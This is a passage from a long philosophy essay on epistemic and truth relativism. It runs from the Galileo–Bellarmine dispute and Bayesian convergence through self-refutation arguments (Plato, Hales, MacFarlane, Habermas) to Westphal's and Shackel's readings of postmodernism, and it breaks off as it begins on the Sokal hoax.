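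Vanrie and Van Dyck reply that the trouble was that each man denied the relevance of the other's evidence, not that there was too little evidence. But Bellarmine's position on Venus doesn't depend on theology, because anyone who knew Tycho's system could see that the planet's phases fitted it as well as they fitted Copernicus's.

Galileo stood apart mainly because he predicted that astronomers would eventually find evidence to decide the question, and they did. In 1838, for example, Friedrich Bessel measured a small yearly shift in the position of a star, as we would expect if the earth moves. To explain this with a stationary earth, one has to suppose that the star itself shifts in time with the sun. Vanrie and Van Dyck would object that citing later astronomy begs the question from Bellarmine's point of view. This objection seems hasty, because Bellarmine had said what he would do if someone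 produced a demonstration. He might have denied that Bessel's measurement was a demonstration, but he could not have called it irrelevant without changing his own rule.

### Two believers and the same evidence

MacFarlane thinks Boghossian should have taken subjective Bayesianism more seriously. On this view, people must update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but may start with any probabilities they like. Since Bellarmine presumably began almost certain that the Bible was right about the sun, he needed stronger evidence than Galileo did. If he updated properly, he was as justified, given his starting point, as Galileo was, given his.

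Suppose that an astronomer thinks it 50% likely that the earth moves and a theologian thinks it 0.1% likely. Both agree that a certain observation is 100 times as likely if the earth moves as if it stands still. The astronomer's odds go from 1:1 to 100:1, and the theologian's go from 1:999 to 100:999. Further observations of the same strength, each independent of the others, have these effects:

| | At the start | After one observation | After two | After three |
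|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer | 50% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| Theologian | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |

The first observation widens the gap between the two from 50 percentage points to about 90. The second narrows it to nine, and after the third it has almost disappeared. In this case a difference in starting beliefs delays agreement without preventing it, although someone who stopped after the first observation might conclude that evidence only hardens people in their own frameworks.

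The observations' independence matters because a second person looking through the same faulty telescope adds very little evidence. The two believers will never converge if the theologian starts with a probability of exactly zero, since Bayes' rule can't change a belief held with complete certainty.

The theologian and the astronomer will also fail to converge if they disagree about the likelihoods. If the theologian thinks that God would have arranged the same appearances whether or not the earth moved, the likelihood ratio is 1, and he stays at 0.1% whatever anyone sees. If he thinks the observation is twice as likely if the earth stands still, perhaps because he suspects a demon of tampering with the telescope, he falls to about 0.05% while the astronomer rises to 99%. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which likelihoods either of them should use. A relativist can therefore say that much of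 a framework consists of judgments about what we should expect to see if a theory is true.

The phases of Venus show that people can agree on how probable an observation is under each theory even when they disagree about a great deal else. Suppose that a Jesuit astronomer in 1610 gave Ptolemy's system a probability of 60%, Tycho's 30% and Copernicus's 10%. The phases were practically impossible on Ptolemy's system and equally likely on the other two. The astronomer should therefore have raised Tycho's system to 75% and Copernicus's to 25%, which leaves Copernicus's still only a third as probable as Tycho's. Bellarmine and the Jesuits did not dispute that the phases ruled out some models, and Tycho's system was gaining followers in this period.

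### Is any starting point as good as another?

Subjective Bayesianism is not quite justification relativism, because it treats Bayes' rule as correct for everyone. Boghossian, in *Epistemic Relativism*, compares it to etiquette. Slurping noodles is rude in some countries and polite in others, but both facts follow from one general rule, to follow local customs. He calls such views "absolutist" relativism and thinks they lose the relativist's best arguments. Someone who accepts one universal rule cannot object that universal rules are mysterious or unknowable, and has to explain why there should be only one.

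He also objects that if people may start with any beliefs, even the craziest can count as justified. Someone who starts out almost certain that the moon is a hologram, and updates correctly, would be as justified as any astronomer.

MacFarlane thinks that trying to state a rule of induction in full leads to views of this kind. The rule requires that we see something "often enough", but how often is enough depends on what else we believe. He cites an example by the statistician I. J. Good, and Boghossian supplies numbers for it in his reply. A person knows that they are in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and the other has 1,000 black crows and one white crow. Each world also has a million other birds. A bird chosen at random turns out to be a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so a person who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should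 now be about 91% confident that *not* all crows are black.

Boghossian answers that the person could have worked out, before seeing any birds, what a black crow would mean in that situation. So there can be one correct standard for everyone even if the conclusions it justifies depend on what a person already knows. This is persuasive about the crows, where the numbers are given, but it doesn't establish how probable the Bible was in 1615 before people looked at the evidence.

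Boghossian treats a less extreme view with more respect. Reasonable jurors can disagree about the same evidence, and some people are more cautious than others. If Marco needs less evidence than Paolo before he believes something, and the evidence falls between their two thresholds, it may be reasonable for Marco to believe it and for Paolo to wait. Boghossian finds this puzzling, since it seems that Marco could then justifiably drop his belief merely by deciding to be more cautious. Still, this view is much weaker than equal validity. If every reasonable person started between 0.1% and 50% confident, and they agreed about the likelihoods, they would all be at least 99.9% confident after the three observations in the table.

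### Kusch's defense of relativism

Kusch replies to Boghossian with a modern example. William Alston, a leading epistemologist, argued in *Perceiving God* (1991) that people can perceive God much as they perceive tables. On his view, if it seems to someone in suitable circumstances that God is telling them something, they have some justification for believing that God is. Other beliefs can override this justification. For instance, an experience that causes despair rather than trust in God may not be genuine. Alston admitted that he could not defend mystical perception without relying on it, but argued that the same is true of ordinary perception. Where his religion conflicted with science about nature or history, he followed science.

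Kusch doesn't accept mystical perception, but he admires Alston's work, finds his system coherent and can't refute it without begging the question. He calls his reaction "epistemic ambivalence", adapting a term the philosopher David Wong used for moral disagreements. Kusch doesn't want to give up his own standards, but he no longer feels they are the only right ones. He concludes that his standards and Alston's can each be only relatively correct.

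Kusch uses this distinction against Boghossian's claim that we may rely on our standards until we meet an impressive rival. He agrees that we may *use* them, since we couldn't think without them. But he doesn't see why this entitles us to call them *absolutely* correct. For the same reason, he thinks a rival system doesn't need a record of success. Even if Alston's book had been a work of fiction, it could have shown that there is no neutral way to compare the two systems.

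Kusch is right that permission to use a standard doesn't show that the standard is absolutely correct. But the lack of a neutral way to compare his standard with Alston's doesn't show that neither is absolutely correct. Kusch recommends relativism partly because it requires the fewest changes from him and Alston, which is not evidence that it is true. An absolutist could respond to Alston with the same respect and say, "One of us is wrong about mystical perception, and it might be me." This fallibilist response also lets both of them keep their standards while they go on arguing.

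A relativist need not believe that all systems of standards are equally valid. In *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, Kusch separates that claim from the weaker one that we can rank systems only by relying on some system. He says that most philosophers who call themselves relativists reject the stronger claim, as Bloor did, so they can criticize other cultures and learn from them. On this account, a relativist can say that laboratories are better than oracles, as long as they admit that they are judging by their own standards.

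Boghossian doubts that this is enough. "By the standards of English courts, this fingerprint is good evidence" only describes those standards, so even someone who thinks English courts are a farce can agree with it. To disagree with that person, a juror has to say that the fingerprint *is* good evidence. Boghossian also asks how two systems can be equally correct if one implies that a fingerprint justifies a verdict and the other implies that it does not. If there are no absolute facts about justification, the second system seems to be right.

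Kusch discusses a possible reply, that relativists speak in two roles. Suppose Otto believes in ghosts because he has read fairy tales. As someone who wants to know whether there are ghosts, the relativist thinks Otto has made a mistake about the evidence, but as a theorist comparing systems, the same relativist finds nobody at fault. Boghossian answers that anyone in both roles believes that Otto is both at fault and not at fault. Separating the roles works if the theorist is only describing Otto's standards, as a historian of chess can describe old rules without playing by them, but not if the theorist is judging whether Otto's reasons are good, because the relativist has already disagreed with him about that.

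### Why relativism rather than scepticism?

Many critics now grant that basic standards cannot be defended without circularity, but question why relativism should follow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Markus Seidel and J. Adam Carter object that a relativist who uses Sextus's argument has accepted too much of the sceptic's case to avoid scepticism. If every standard is equally unjustified, it is hard to see how using one locally could make anybody's belief justified.

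Steven Hales argues for relativism by elimination. He considers a deadlocked dispute about the soul between a philosopher of mind and someone who relies on the Catholic catechism. They can compromise, argue until one gives in, look for an ambiguity, become sceptics or become relativists. Hales thinks relativism is the most satisfactory choice and that scepticism amounts to giving up. Carter answers that a belief can end a quarrel without being true. Two neighbours who disagree about where a boundary runs might make peace by agreeing that it has no exact position, even if the land registry has a precise map.

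Some epistemologists, called reliabilists, avoid the circle. They say that looking at things justifies beliefs if it is a reliable way to form them, whether or not anyone can prove that it is. But this doesn't help much in an argument, since Bellarmine could say that inspiration is reliable too. It also seems to allow a person to test a fuel gauge by repeatedly believing its readings and counting each one as evidence that the gauge is accurate.

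Sankey recommends Chisholm's particularism as an answer to the relativist as well as the sceptic. We are surer that some particular beliefs are knowledge than of any theory of standards, so we can judge the standards by how well they fit those cases. This seems the most promising approach, and Galileo's readers could do something similar by testing a telescope on ships and towers before pointing it at the sky. It works less well for mystical perception, because Alston and Kusch don't agree on any cases in which someone has heard from God.

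### What happens to truth?

Relativism about justification does not make most truths relative. The earth moved in 1615 regardless of what anyone was entitled to believe, and Kusch points out that Rorty's remarks about Bellarmine do not deny this. Rorty did doubt that truth is something to aim at, but that is a separate issue. The problem of the criterion also concerns how we can tell which claims are true, not what truth is.

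Claims about justification itself are an exception. If the justification of Galileo's belief depends on a framework, the sentence "Galileo's belief was justified" must either leave the framework unstated, as "It is raining" leaves the place unstated, or be true only relative to a framework. The second option is a local relativism about truth, which applies to claims about justification but not to claims about the planets.

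Justification relativism also doesn't make truth unreachable. Galileo could be right that the earth moves without having an argument that would convince every possible opponent, and Ben was right about the milk with no argument at all. We do lose a neutral proof that our methods are the right ones. But absolutists have no such proof either, so if lacking one put truth out of reach, it would be out of reach for them too.

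But if truth doesn't depend on frameworks, the relativist faces a difficulty. Suppose that over 100 days a weather forecaster is right about rain 85 times and a tossed coin is right 50 times. If whether it rained doesn't depend on anyone's framework, then neither does the fact that the forecaster's method led to the truth more often. People who trust the coin may count the wet days differently, but they may have miscounted. Since justification is supposed to support the truth of a belief, the forecaster's better record looks like a framework-independent reason to call the forecaster's standards better.

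A relativist can answer that justification is about whether people reason responsibly with what they have, not how often they are right. In that sense Bellarmine and Galileo may both have been justified. But an absolutist can accept that both reasoned responsibly, which is a much weaker claim than that neither one's standards were better. To defend the stronger claim, the relativist has to say either that getting things right more often doesn't make standards better, or that whether it rained is relative too.

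## Does the denial of absolute truth refute itself?

A relativist who says that even the truth about whether it rained yesterday is relative has become a truth relativist. The oldest objection to truth relativism is that it refutes itself. If every truth is relative, then that claim is apparently relative too. Critics have used the same kind of argument against many kinds of doubt about absolute truth. It works very well against one of the five claims and not at all against another.

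### Plato's argument against Protagoras

Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BC, held that man is the measure of all things. In Harold Fowler's 1921 translation of Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates takes this to mean that whatever appears to each person "really is to him to whom it appears". If a wind feels cold to one person and warm to another, it is cold for the first and warm for the second, and neither is mistaken.

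Socrates points out that nearly everybody thinks some people know better than others. In wars, in illness and at sea, people treat whoever is in charge as a god. So most people believe that Protagoras is wrong. Socrates remarks that the doctrine must be more false than true by as much as its opponents outnumber its supporters, and then derives what he calls "a very pretty result". Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

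1. Every judgement is true.
2. Someone judges that (1) is false.
3. So it is true that (1) is false.
4. So (1) is false.

The argument validly refutes the claim that every judgement is true, but Protagoras said that every judgement is true *for the person who makes it*. Applied to this doctrine, the argument shows only that it is false for the people who reject it, and Protagoras can accept that.

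Some scholars think Plato forgot the qualification. Myles Burnyeat, who published two influential papers on the argument in 1976, found this hard to believe. Plato had stated the doctrine carefully just before. He had also made Theodorus, a distinguished mathematician and a friend of Protagoras, take over from the young Theaetetus so that the doctrine would get a serious hearing.

Burnyeat argued that Protagoras contradicts himself even with the qualification in place. Chappell, in *Reading the περιτροπή*, quotes him as saying that Protagoras puts everyone in his own "relativistic world", but that this claim forces Protagoras to admit that no one lives in one. According to Protagoras, things in Socrates's world are as Socrates believes them to be. If Socrates believes that the temperature of the wind does not depend on what he thinks, then in his world it does not, and he is an exception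 to a doctrine about everybody.

This reasoning moves from "It is true for Socrates that his beliefs don't settle the temperature" to "His beliefs don't settle the temperature". That step is fair against someone who explains "true for Socrates" as "true in Socrates's world", because what that world is like is then a plain fact about Socrates. A relativist who doesn't believe in private worlds can reject the step. Burnyeat also argued, against that relativist, that to assert anything is to put it forward as absolutely true.

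In *Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras*, MacFarlane (2024) doubts that Plato's Protagoras was a truth relativist. He suggests that "true for Ana" is only a general way of saying things like "cold for Ana" and "sweet for Ana". The wind can be cold for Ana and warm for Ben, as a suitcase can be heavy for a child and light for an adult, and both claims about the wind are absolutely true. If MacFarlane is right, Plato was attacking a different view from the one modern relativists defend, although their critics still use his argument against them.

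### If nothing is true

Self-refutation is easiest to prove against truth denial, because the proof needs only the equivalence schema:

1. Suppose that no statement is true.
2. By the schema, "No statement is true" is true if, and only if, no statement is true.
3. So "No statement is true" is true.
4. So at least one statement is true, which contradicts (1).

"No statement is true" is false, since snow is white and so "snow is white" is true. It is not a paradox like "This sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction whether we accept or reject it.

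Because of such paradoxes, philosophers often restrict the schema, and a truth denier might ask to exempt the thesis too. But if the schema still covers ordinary sentences, the truth denier must still deny both that snow is white and that it isn't. Making an exception for tautologies, as the young Nietzsche did, doesn't help either. "No statement is true except tautologies" is not itself a tautology, so if it were true, it would be a counterexample to itself.

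The truth denier can avoid contradiction only by using "true" in a sense that doesn't satisfy the schema, such as "perfectly matching the thing in itself". The thesis may then be consistent, but it no longer implies that snow isn't white.

### The truth relativist's dilemma

Truth relativists say that every truth holds only relative to some framework. If this thesis holds in every framework, it is an absolute truth and therefore a counterexample to itself. If it holds only in the relativist's own framework, it does not contradict itself, but people with other frameworks seem to have no reason to accept it.

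Auguste Comte, the founder of sociology, declared that everything is relative and added that this was the only absolute. But this one exception implies others. If it is absolutely true that every other truth is relative, it is also absolutely true that truths about rocks are relative, that truths about rivers are relative, and so on. A relativist who makes Comte's exception has to explain why so many philosophical claims are absolutely true when no claim in geology is.

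Local relativists avoid the dilemma because a thesis such as "Moral truths are relative" is not itself a moral claim. But in defending their view this way, they accept that some truths are absolute, so they can no longer object to absolute truth as such. They also need a reason for treating moral truths as relative and geological truths as absolute.

Other relativists accept that their thesis is only relatively true. Protagoras could say that relativism is true for him and false for Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why he would then argue for it, since people normally argue to show that their opponents are wrong.

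A relativist might answer that what is true for someone is what they would believe if they reasoned well by their own standards and had all the relevant information, rather than whatever they happen to believe. People can then be wrong by their own standards, and a relativist can try to show absolutists that their own standards lead to relativism. This is a sensible way to argue, and people often do it in politics. But a relativist who persuaded everybody this way would have shown that relativism is true in every framework, and so would have refuted it.

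Denying absolute truth also threatens to start a regress, which Searle describes in The New York Review of Books. Suppose that "The first Americans crossed the Bering Strait" means "According to a theory we accept, the first Americans crossed the Bering Strait". If every claim must be reinterpreted this way, so must the new one, which becomes "According to a theory we accept, there is a theory we accept, and according to that theory...". Because this never ends, the original claim would have to mean something infinitely long, which nobody can mean.

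Relativists can avoid the regress by denying that the framework is part of what a speaker says. Similarly, someone who says "It's raining" in English doesn't say that they are speaking English, even though the language affects whether the sentence is true. But relativists still have to explain what it is to assert something without putting it forward as absolutely true. According to Searle, Boghossian thinks the traditional dilemma is serious but not decisive.

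### Hales and the logic of perspectives

In *A Consistent Relativism* (1997), the philosopher Steven Hales treats relative truth like possibility. A claim is relatively true if it is true in at least one perspective, just as a claim is possible if it is true in at least one possible situation. A claim is absolutely true if it is true in all perspectives.

Hales concedes that "everything is relative" refutes itself. If that claim is itself relative, then it is untrue in some perspective, and in that perspective something is absolute. In the 3:16 interview *Luck Skepticism, Nietzsche, Relativism and Other Intrigues*, he adds a principle from the logic of possibility and necessity, that whatever is relatively absolute is absolute. It follows that something is absolute.

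A global relativist has little reason to accept Hales's principle. Suppose that in one community's perspective it is absolutely true that the moon is a god. The principle implies that this would then be absolutely true for everyone, so any community could make its beliefs true for the rest of us just by regarding them as absolute.

Hales recommends saying instead that everything true is relatively true. This is consistent, since a claim that is true in all perspectives is true in at least one. But a review of his book *Relativism and the Foundations of Philosophy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the thesis is compatible with every claim's being absolutely true. An absolutist can therefore accept it, just as someone who thinks that everything happens by necessity can agree that whatever happens is possible. To get an interesting relativism, Hales has to add that some truths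 hold in only some perspectives, and show which ones.

A bolder relativism might still be consistent. Ressler (2012), in *Thoroughly Relativistic Perspectives*, constructed five formal systems and found that each allowed at least one perspective that was relativistic throughout. When he extended the systems so that they could express how statements fare in a perspective, only one still did, and it used a non-standard modal logic. So global relativism isn't necessarily inconsistent, but it is much harder to keep consistent once relativists can talk about perspectives, as they want to do.

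### Truth that depends on who is assessing

MacFarlane has done the most to explain what a relativist's assertion could be. Suppose Ana loves licorice when she is ten and says, "Licorice is tasty". At thirty she can't stand it, and her brother reminds her of what she said. If she meant only "I like the taste of licorice", she has nothing to take back. But MacFarlane thinks people do take such remarks back and say they were wrong.

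MacFarlane proposes that the truth of the remark depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it. The remark is true as assessed by Ana at ten and false as assessed by Ana at thirty, although it is about licorice, not about Ana. He calls claims like this assessment-sensitive. On a more moderate relativism, the adult should say that the child's judgement was accurate because it fitted the child's tastes, but MacFarlane holds that the adult should call it inaccurate.

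The account includes rules for speakers. Ana may call licorice tasty if she likes it now, and she should take the remark back if somebody challenges it after she stops liking licorice. These rules help to answer an objection by Gareth Evans, who asked what speakers could be aiming at if a remark that is correct today will be incorrect later. They also answer Burnyeat, because they explain Ana's commitments without mentioning absolute truth. The account also preserves the equivalence schema, since anyone who assesses "Licorice is tasty" as true will also agree that licorice is tasty.

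Some philosophers have extended this idea to all truths. *Paradox and Relativism* and Mitchell's *Is Global Truth-Relativism Self-Refuting?* both conclude that this global relativism does not refute itself, though *Paradox and Relativism* does not try to show that it is plausible.

Relativism about geology isn't very plausible. Ana took back her claim about the milk because she opened the fridge and found that the milk was gone, not because her standards had changed. A relativist about geology would have to show that a geologist who moves to another culture should take back the claim that a rock is three billion years old, even if nobody has learned anything new about the rock. MacFarlane's own examples are claims about what is tasty, what someone knows, what will happen, what might be the case and what people ought to do. He has made truth relativism intelligible, but that is no reason to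 apply it to geology.

### Could there be a wholly different framework?

Some relativists claim that other people's frameworks are so different from ours that neither side can translate what the other says. In a 1974 paper, Donald Davidson argued that this makes no sense. His argument, in outline, is:

1. We can interpret a language only if we assume that its speakers are mostly right, judged by what we ourselves believe.
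2. So if we can interpret people, they share many of our beliefs, and their framework is not wholly different from ours.
3. If we cannot interpret them at all, we have no reason to think that they are speaking a language.
4. So we can never have reason to think that anyone has a wholly different framework.

Suppose a linguist hears villagers use the same word whenever it rains, and guesses that it means "rain". If she thought the villagers were usually wrong about the weather, the word could just as well mean "sunshine", and she could not begin to translate their language.

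The third step of Davidson's argument is the weakest. If aliens landed in a spaceship and chattered to each other, we would have good reason to think they were talking even if nobody ever understood a word. But a relativist needs to be able to say that something true for us is false for them, and we couldn't say that without understanding them. So the argument still deprives relativists of their most dramatic examples.

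We can partly translate other frameworks. Hilary Putnam imagined two people counting the objects on a table. One counts three. The other, who thinks that any group of objects makes up a further object, counts seven by adding the three pairs and the group of three. Putnam concluded that the number of objects depends on a choice of concepts. But the two answers don't conflict once we know what each person is counting. Searle compares the case to a dinner party with eight guests, who are also four couples.

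Davidson's argument doesn't undermine MacFarlane's position. Someone who loves licorice and someone who hates it understand each other, so their disagreement doesn't require an untranslatable language.

### Facts made by facts

Fact constructionists don't face quite the same dilemma as truth relativists, because they can say that their own thesis is a constructed fact that now holds for everybody. Their problem is explaining how facts are constructed. If social activity produced the fact that water contains hydrogen, then it is also a fact that this activity took place. Some other activity must have produced that second fact, and so on. The series either never ends or stops at a fact that nobody constructed.

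A constructionist might answer that some activities produce the fact that they took place. When two people make a promise, for instance, they make it a fact that they promised. But in the same sense, a volcano that erupts makes it a fact that it erupted, and no society is involved. So a constructionist who gives this answer has no reason left to think that every fact depends on people. The regress doesn't affect someone who holds only that certain facts, such as those about mental illness, are constructed.

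### Boghossian and Herrnstein Smith

In *Constructivist and Relativist Conceptions of Knowledge in Contemporary (Anti-)Epistemology*, Boghossian (2002) aims the self-refutation argument at justification relativism. He is replying to the literary scholar Barbara Herrnstein Smith, who had written that recent work in several fields indicated a need to revise traditional ideas about knowledge. Boghossian asks whether she would add that this claim is justified only relative to her own perspective, and that readers who don't share it may ignore her. He thinks she clearly would not. He takes her "tone of rebuke" to show that she thinks anyone who wants to believe what is true should change their mind.

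Boghossian makes a similar objection to the claim that evidence never fully explains what scientists believe and political values always explain the rest. People who make this claim support it with evidence from the history of science. By their own account, that evidence can't fully explain why they believe the claim, so their politics must be part of the explanation. Boghossian wonders why anyone with different politics should agree with them.

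In *Reply to an Analytic Philosopher*, Smith denies that she or any constructivist holds that reasons depend on politics. Her main objection is that Boghossian's argument begs the question by assuming the notions of belief, reason and truth that constructivists want to replace. She thinks of beliefs as habits of perceiving and acting that experience strengthens or weakens, not as separate true or false propositions in the mind. She thinks of truth as a stable and effective coordination among what people say, experience and do.

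Boghossian had expected this complaint. He says the argument presupposes only that when we believe something, we think there are reasons for it that are general enough to recommend to people with other perspectives. Smith answers that it presupposes quite a bit more. She also rewrites her sentence to clarify that the recent work has indicated to many people in the relevant fields ("not to everyone, of course") that revision is needed. She would not be surprised if an analytic philosopher found it strange, but she expects many readers, judging from their own perspectives, to find the new ideas more useful than the old ones.

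The rewritten sentence is consistent, so Boghossian has not shown that Smith contradicts herself. But she is less mild elsewhere, calling one of his statements about sociologists of science "either seriously ignorant or seriously irresponsible". She surely means that he is wrong about the sociologists, not just that readers with her tastes will think so. Derrida used the word "false" in much the same way about people who misread him.

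Justification relativists can better explain why anyone should listen to them. A reason that is good only relative to a set of standards can still be good relative to standards other than the speaker's. Boghossian accepts deduction and the evidence of the senses, so a relativist's argument that uses nothing else is justified by his standards as well as the relativist's. The relativist can't recommend it to someone who rejects deduction, but an absolutist would have no more success with that person.

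The claim that justification is relative can also be absolutely true without contradiction, because it is about justification, not truth. The self-refutation argument therefore doesn't show that justification relativism is false. At most, it shows that relativists can't claim that everyone, whatever their standards, has good reason to accept their view.

### Using reason against reason

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), accused Nietzsche's successors, including Foucault and Derrida, of performative contradiction, a conflict between what people say and what they must assume in order to say it. If Ana rings her brother and says "I am not talking to you at the moment", saying it to him makes it false, even though the sentence does not contradict itself and is true most of the time.

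Habermas thought that anyone who seriously asserts something claims that it is true and is obliged to defend it with reasons if somebody objects. A critic who argues that all reasoning is power in disguise wants readers to agree because the argument is good, not because somebody has forced them to. The critic therefore relies on a difference between good arguments and force that the conclusion denies.

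This is a good objection to the critic, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Ana's sentence would have been true if she had not rung her brother. Similarly, all reasoning may be power in disguise, even if nobody can consistently argue that it is. But critics can't present a claim as a finding of their research if nobody can consistently argue for it.

The force of Habermas's charge also depends on how much of reason Foucault rejects. A historian can use ordinary evidence to argue that nineteenth-century psychiatrists owed their authority to the police and the courts, without implying that all evidence is worthless. Foucault seems to be doing this kind of history when he cites old manuals for parents. Habermas would need to show that Foucault also meant to discredit the kind of reasoning we use to interpret them.

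### Are you certain that nothing is certain?

People sometimes try to show that fallibilism refutes itself by asking fallibilists whether they are certain of it. A fallibilist can consistently answer "No". Suppose Ana is 95% confident that no belief deserves complete certainty. She gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that some belief does, perhaps "I exist" or "2 + 2 = 4". This fits her fallibilism, which says she should be less than certain of everything. She would be inconsistent only if she were 100% confident, because she would then be treating one belief as certain while holding that no belief deserves it.

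Someone who says that nothing is certain, but allows that she could be wrong, admits that something might be certain. This doesn't contradict her claim, just as a forecaster who gives a 95% chance of rain doesn't contradict himself by admitting that it might stay dry.

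## Is the modest reading fair, or a retreat from a bolder claim?

The charge of self-refutation defeats the view that no statement is true, but it does not affect the more modest view that nobody can be certain. Defenders of Foucault, Derrida and the others therefore have good reason to attribute the modest view to them, and critics suspect that the defenders do so only when somebody objects.

### The case for charity

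Under the principle of charity, readers interpret an author as holding the most defensible view consistent with the text. If Ana says "Everybody was at the party", she means everybody in some limited group, such as her friends, and naming a stranger in Peru who wasn't there doesn't refute her. But a charitable reading still has to fit what was said. If Ana adds that her dentist was there, and the dentist was in Peru at the time, readers can't rescue her claim by taking it to be about someone else.

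In *Appropriating Postmodernism* (1997), the Christian philosopher Merold Westphal gives a charitable reading of Nietzsche, Heidegger, Derrida, Foucault and Rorty. He sums up what they share in the slogan "The truth is that there is no Truth". By "Truth" he means knowledge that even God could not improve on, free of any perspective, culture or interest. The five deny that humans ever have such knowledge, because we always think in a particular language at a particular time, and because we tend to edit what we find to suit ourselves. Westphal says they keep the everyday distinction between true and false, and he calls "anything goes" a straw man.

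Westphal illustrates this with a father who tells his three-year-old son not to suck on coins because they have little invisible bugs on them. The boy has never heard of bacteria. Westphal calls the boy's belief true but not True, since it is how a child ought to think about coins, although adults know better. He thinks our best theories may compare to God's knowledge as the boy's belief compares to his father's.

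The example doesn't quite work. By the equivalence schema, "There are bugs on the coin" is true if and only if there are bugs on the coin. The boy's belief is therefore true if "bugs" loosely includes bacteria. Otherwise it is false, though useful and well justified, since he has every reason to trust his father. Westphal explains small-t truth as what we ought to think, which is closer to justification than to truth. But the main point of his reading survives, because limits on what humans can know don't limit what is the case.

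The modest reading is still bolder than saying that people make mistakes. Westphal points out that Plato, Descartes and Locke agreed that we often get things wrong. But they thought that with the right method we could sometimes get things perfectly right, and the postmodernists, as he reads them, deny this.

Westphal calls his version an appropriation, meaning that he keeps the five authors' arguments, drops some of their conclusions and moves what is left into a religious setting. He doesn't say that they would accept it. He complains that secular postmodernists slide from "we have no absolute insight" to "there is no absolute insight". Justifying that step would require showing that no mind could do better than ours, and he can't find even a bad argument for this. He accuses some believers of the opposite slide, from "there is something Absolute" to "our statements about it are absolute".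 His own formula is that there is Truth but humans have no access to it.

Westphal makes a good case that the arguments support only the modest claim. But he also complains about a slide into the bolder one, and because he is a sympathetic reader, his complaint is evidence that some of these writers went further.

### The tower and the land around it

Nicholas Shackel thinks postmodernists systematically claim more than they defend. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel 2005) uses "postmodernist" to cover Lyotard, Rorty, the deconstructionists and the strong programme, among others. The simplest device he describes is the "Troll's Truism", a sentence with a trivial reading and an exciting one. His main example is the claim that anything constructed could be constructed differently. The trivial reading is that people could have used other words and formed other beliefs, while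 the exciting one is that truth and the world itself are our products and therefore arbitrary.

Shackel gives a clearer example in a later post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. A speaker says that "morality is socially constructed", which sounds like the claim that each society decides what is right. The speaker then explains that "morality" means people's *beliefs* about right and wrong, which of course they partly learn from one another.

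On a larger scale, Shackel compares postmodernism to a medieval castle. The bailey was pleasant land inside a ditch, and the motte was a mound with a dark, damp stone tower that was very hard to capture. People lived in the bailey, retreated to the tower when attackers crossed the ditch, and came out again after the attackers left. In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, supporters assert an exciting claim, defend only a trivial one under criticism, and return to the exciting one afterwards. Shackel insists that the doctrine is not itself a fallacy, because it is a set of claims rather than a bad argument. But it makes fallacies easy, especially offering arguments for the trivial claim as if they supported the exciting one.

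Shackel applies this to Foucault's proposal to understand "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. Perhaps Foucault was only giving the word a new meaning, like Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that by "glory" he means a nice knock-down argument. Shackel tests this by replacing "truth" in Foucault's text with the definition. The striking claim that truth is already power then becomes the observation that a system for producing statements involves power.

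If Foucault was instead offering a theory of what makes statements true, Shackel argues that the theory is false. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

1. A statement is true if, and only if, society produces it through its ordered procedures.
2. "The sun revolves around the earth" is true if, and only if, the sun revolves around the earth.
3. In the ancient world, society produced the statement "The sun revolves around the earth" through such procedures.
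4. So, by (1), the statement was true in the ancient world.
5. So, by (2), the sun revolved around the earth in the ancient world.

We could apply the same argument to our own society and conclude that the earth now goes round the sun, so the solar system would have rearranged itself when astronomers changed their minds. Foucault couldn't avoid this conclusion by rejecting the correspondence theory, because the second premise doesn't depend on that theory.

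The argument refutes its first premise, but that premise is Shackel's, not Foucault's. Foucault's definition identifies truth with a system, and a single statement about the sun is not a system. To get a theory of true statements, Shackel has to add that a statement is true when the system produces it. A page earlier, Foucault also says that by "truth" he doesn't mean the truths people discover. Shackel quotes this disclaimer but treats it as poor craftsmanship that reveals the trick. Foucault could equally well be telling readers what he means. If a critic takes every bold sentence as sincere and every clarification as a slip, no author could show that they held the modest view.

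Shackel also labels fourteen expressions in one of Foucault's paragraphs: eight with the new meaning, three with the ordinary meaning and three with both. This is good evidence that the paragraph is confusing, but it doesn't show that Foucault reached any conclusion by switching between the two meanings.

### Bloor's banknotes and Lyotard's crisis

Bloor defines knowledge, for the sociologist's purposes, as whatever people take to be knowledge: the beliefs they confidently hold, live by and collectively endorse. Shackel objects that this trivializes one of the field's important questions, whether scientific institutions are a reliable way of finding things out. On Bloor's definition, we can ask only whether collectively endorsed beliefs are collectively endorsed.

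Shackel has a better target in a passage where Bloor discusses truth. Bloor argues that we can't "play God" and compare our understanding of reality with reality itself. He concludes that true beliefs form a social class, like valid banknotes or husbands, whose members belong to it because of how people treat them. Shackel asks why people treat some beliefs as true. If it is because things are as the beliefs say, then truth depends on the world after all. If it is because the community endorses them, then the sun did go round the earth when the community endorsed that belief.

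Bloor has a partial answer, since by his comparison a belief could be false even if everyone endorsed it, just as a banknote can be forged even if every shop accepts it. But a community sets the rules for banknotes, and if truth works the same way, the stress theory of ulcers was true for as long as it passed medicine's accepted tests. This is hard to reconcile with Bloor's interview with Briatte, where he is impatient with people who say that something is true for one person and not for another. The passage also contains the slide that Westphal describes, from the lack of a God's-eye view to a conclusion about truth itself.

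Shackel argues that Lyotard, in his use of the word "legitimation", conflates whether science produces knowledge with whether that knowledge is worth having. Shackel says this makes knowledge itself seem to be in crisis when people stop believing grand stories about progress. He finds it laughable that anyone should need such a story to know that it is raining, or how stiff steel is. But he also says that Lyotard only hints at the radical conclusion and that later writers asserted it.

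### Sokal's hoax and Fish's reply

In the spring of 1996 the cultural-studies journal *Social Text* published an article on quantum gravity by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. It described the belief in an external world, with properties independent of human beings, as a dogma, and stated that physical reality "is at bottom a social and linguistic construct". Three weeks later, Sokal revealed in the magazine *Lingua Franca* that the article was a parody.

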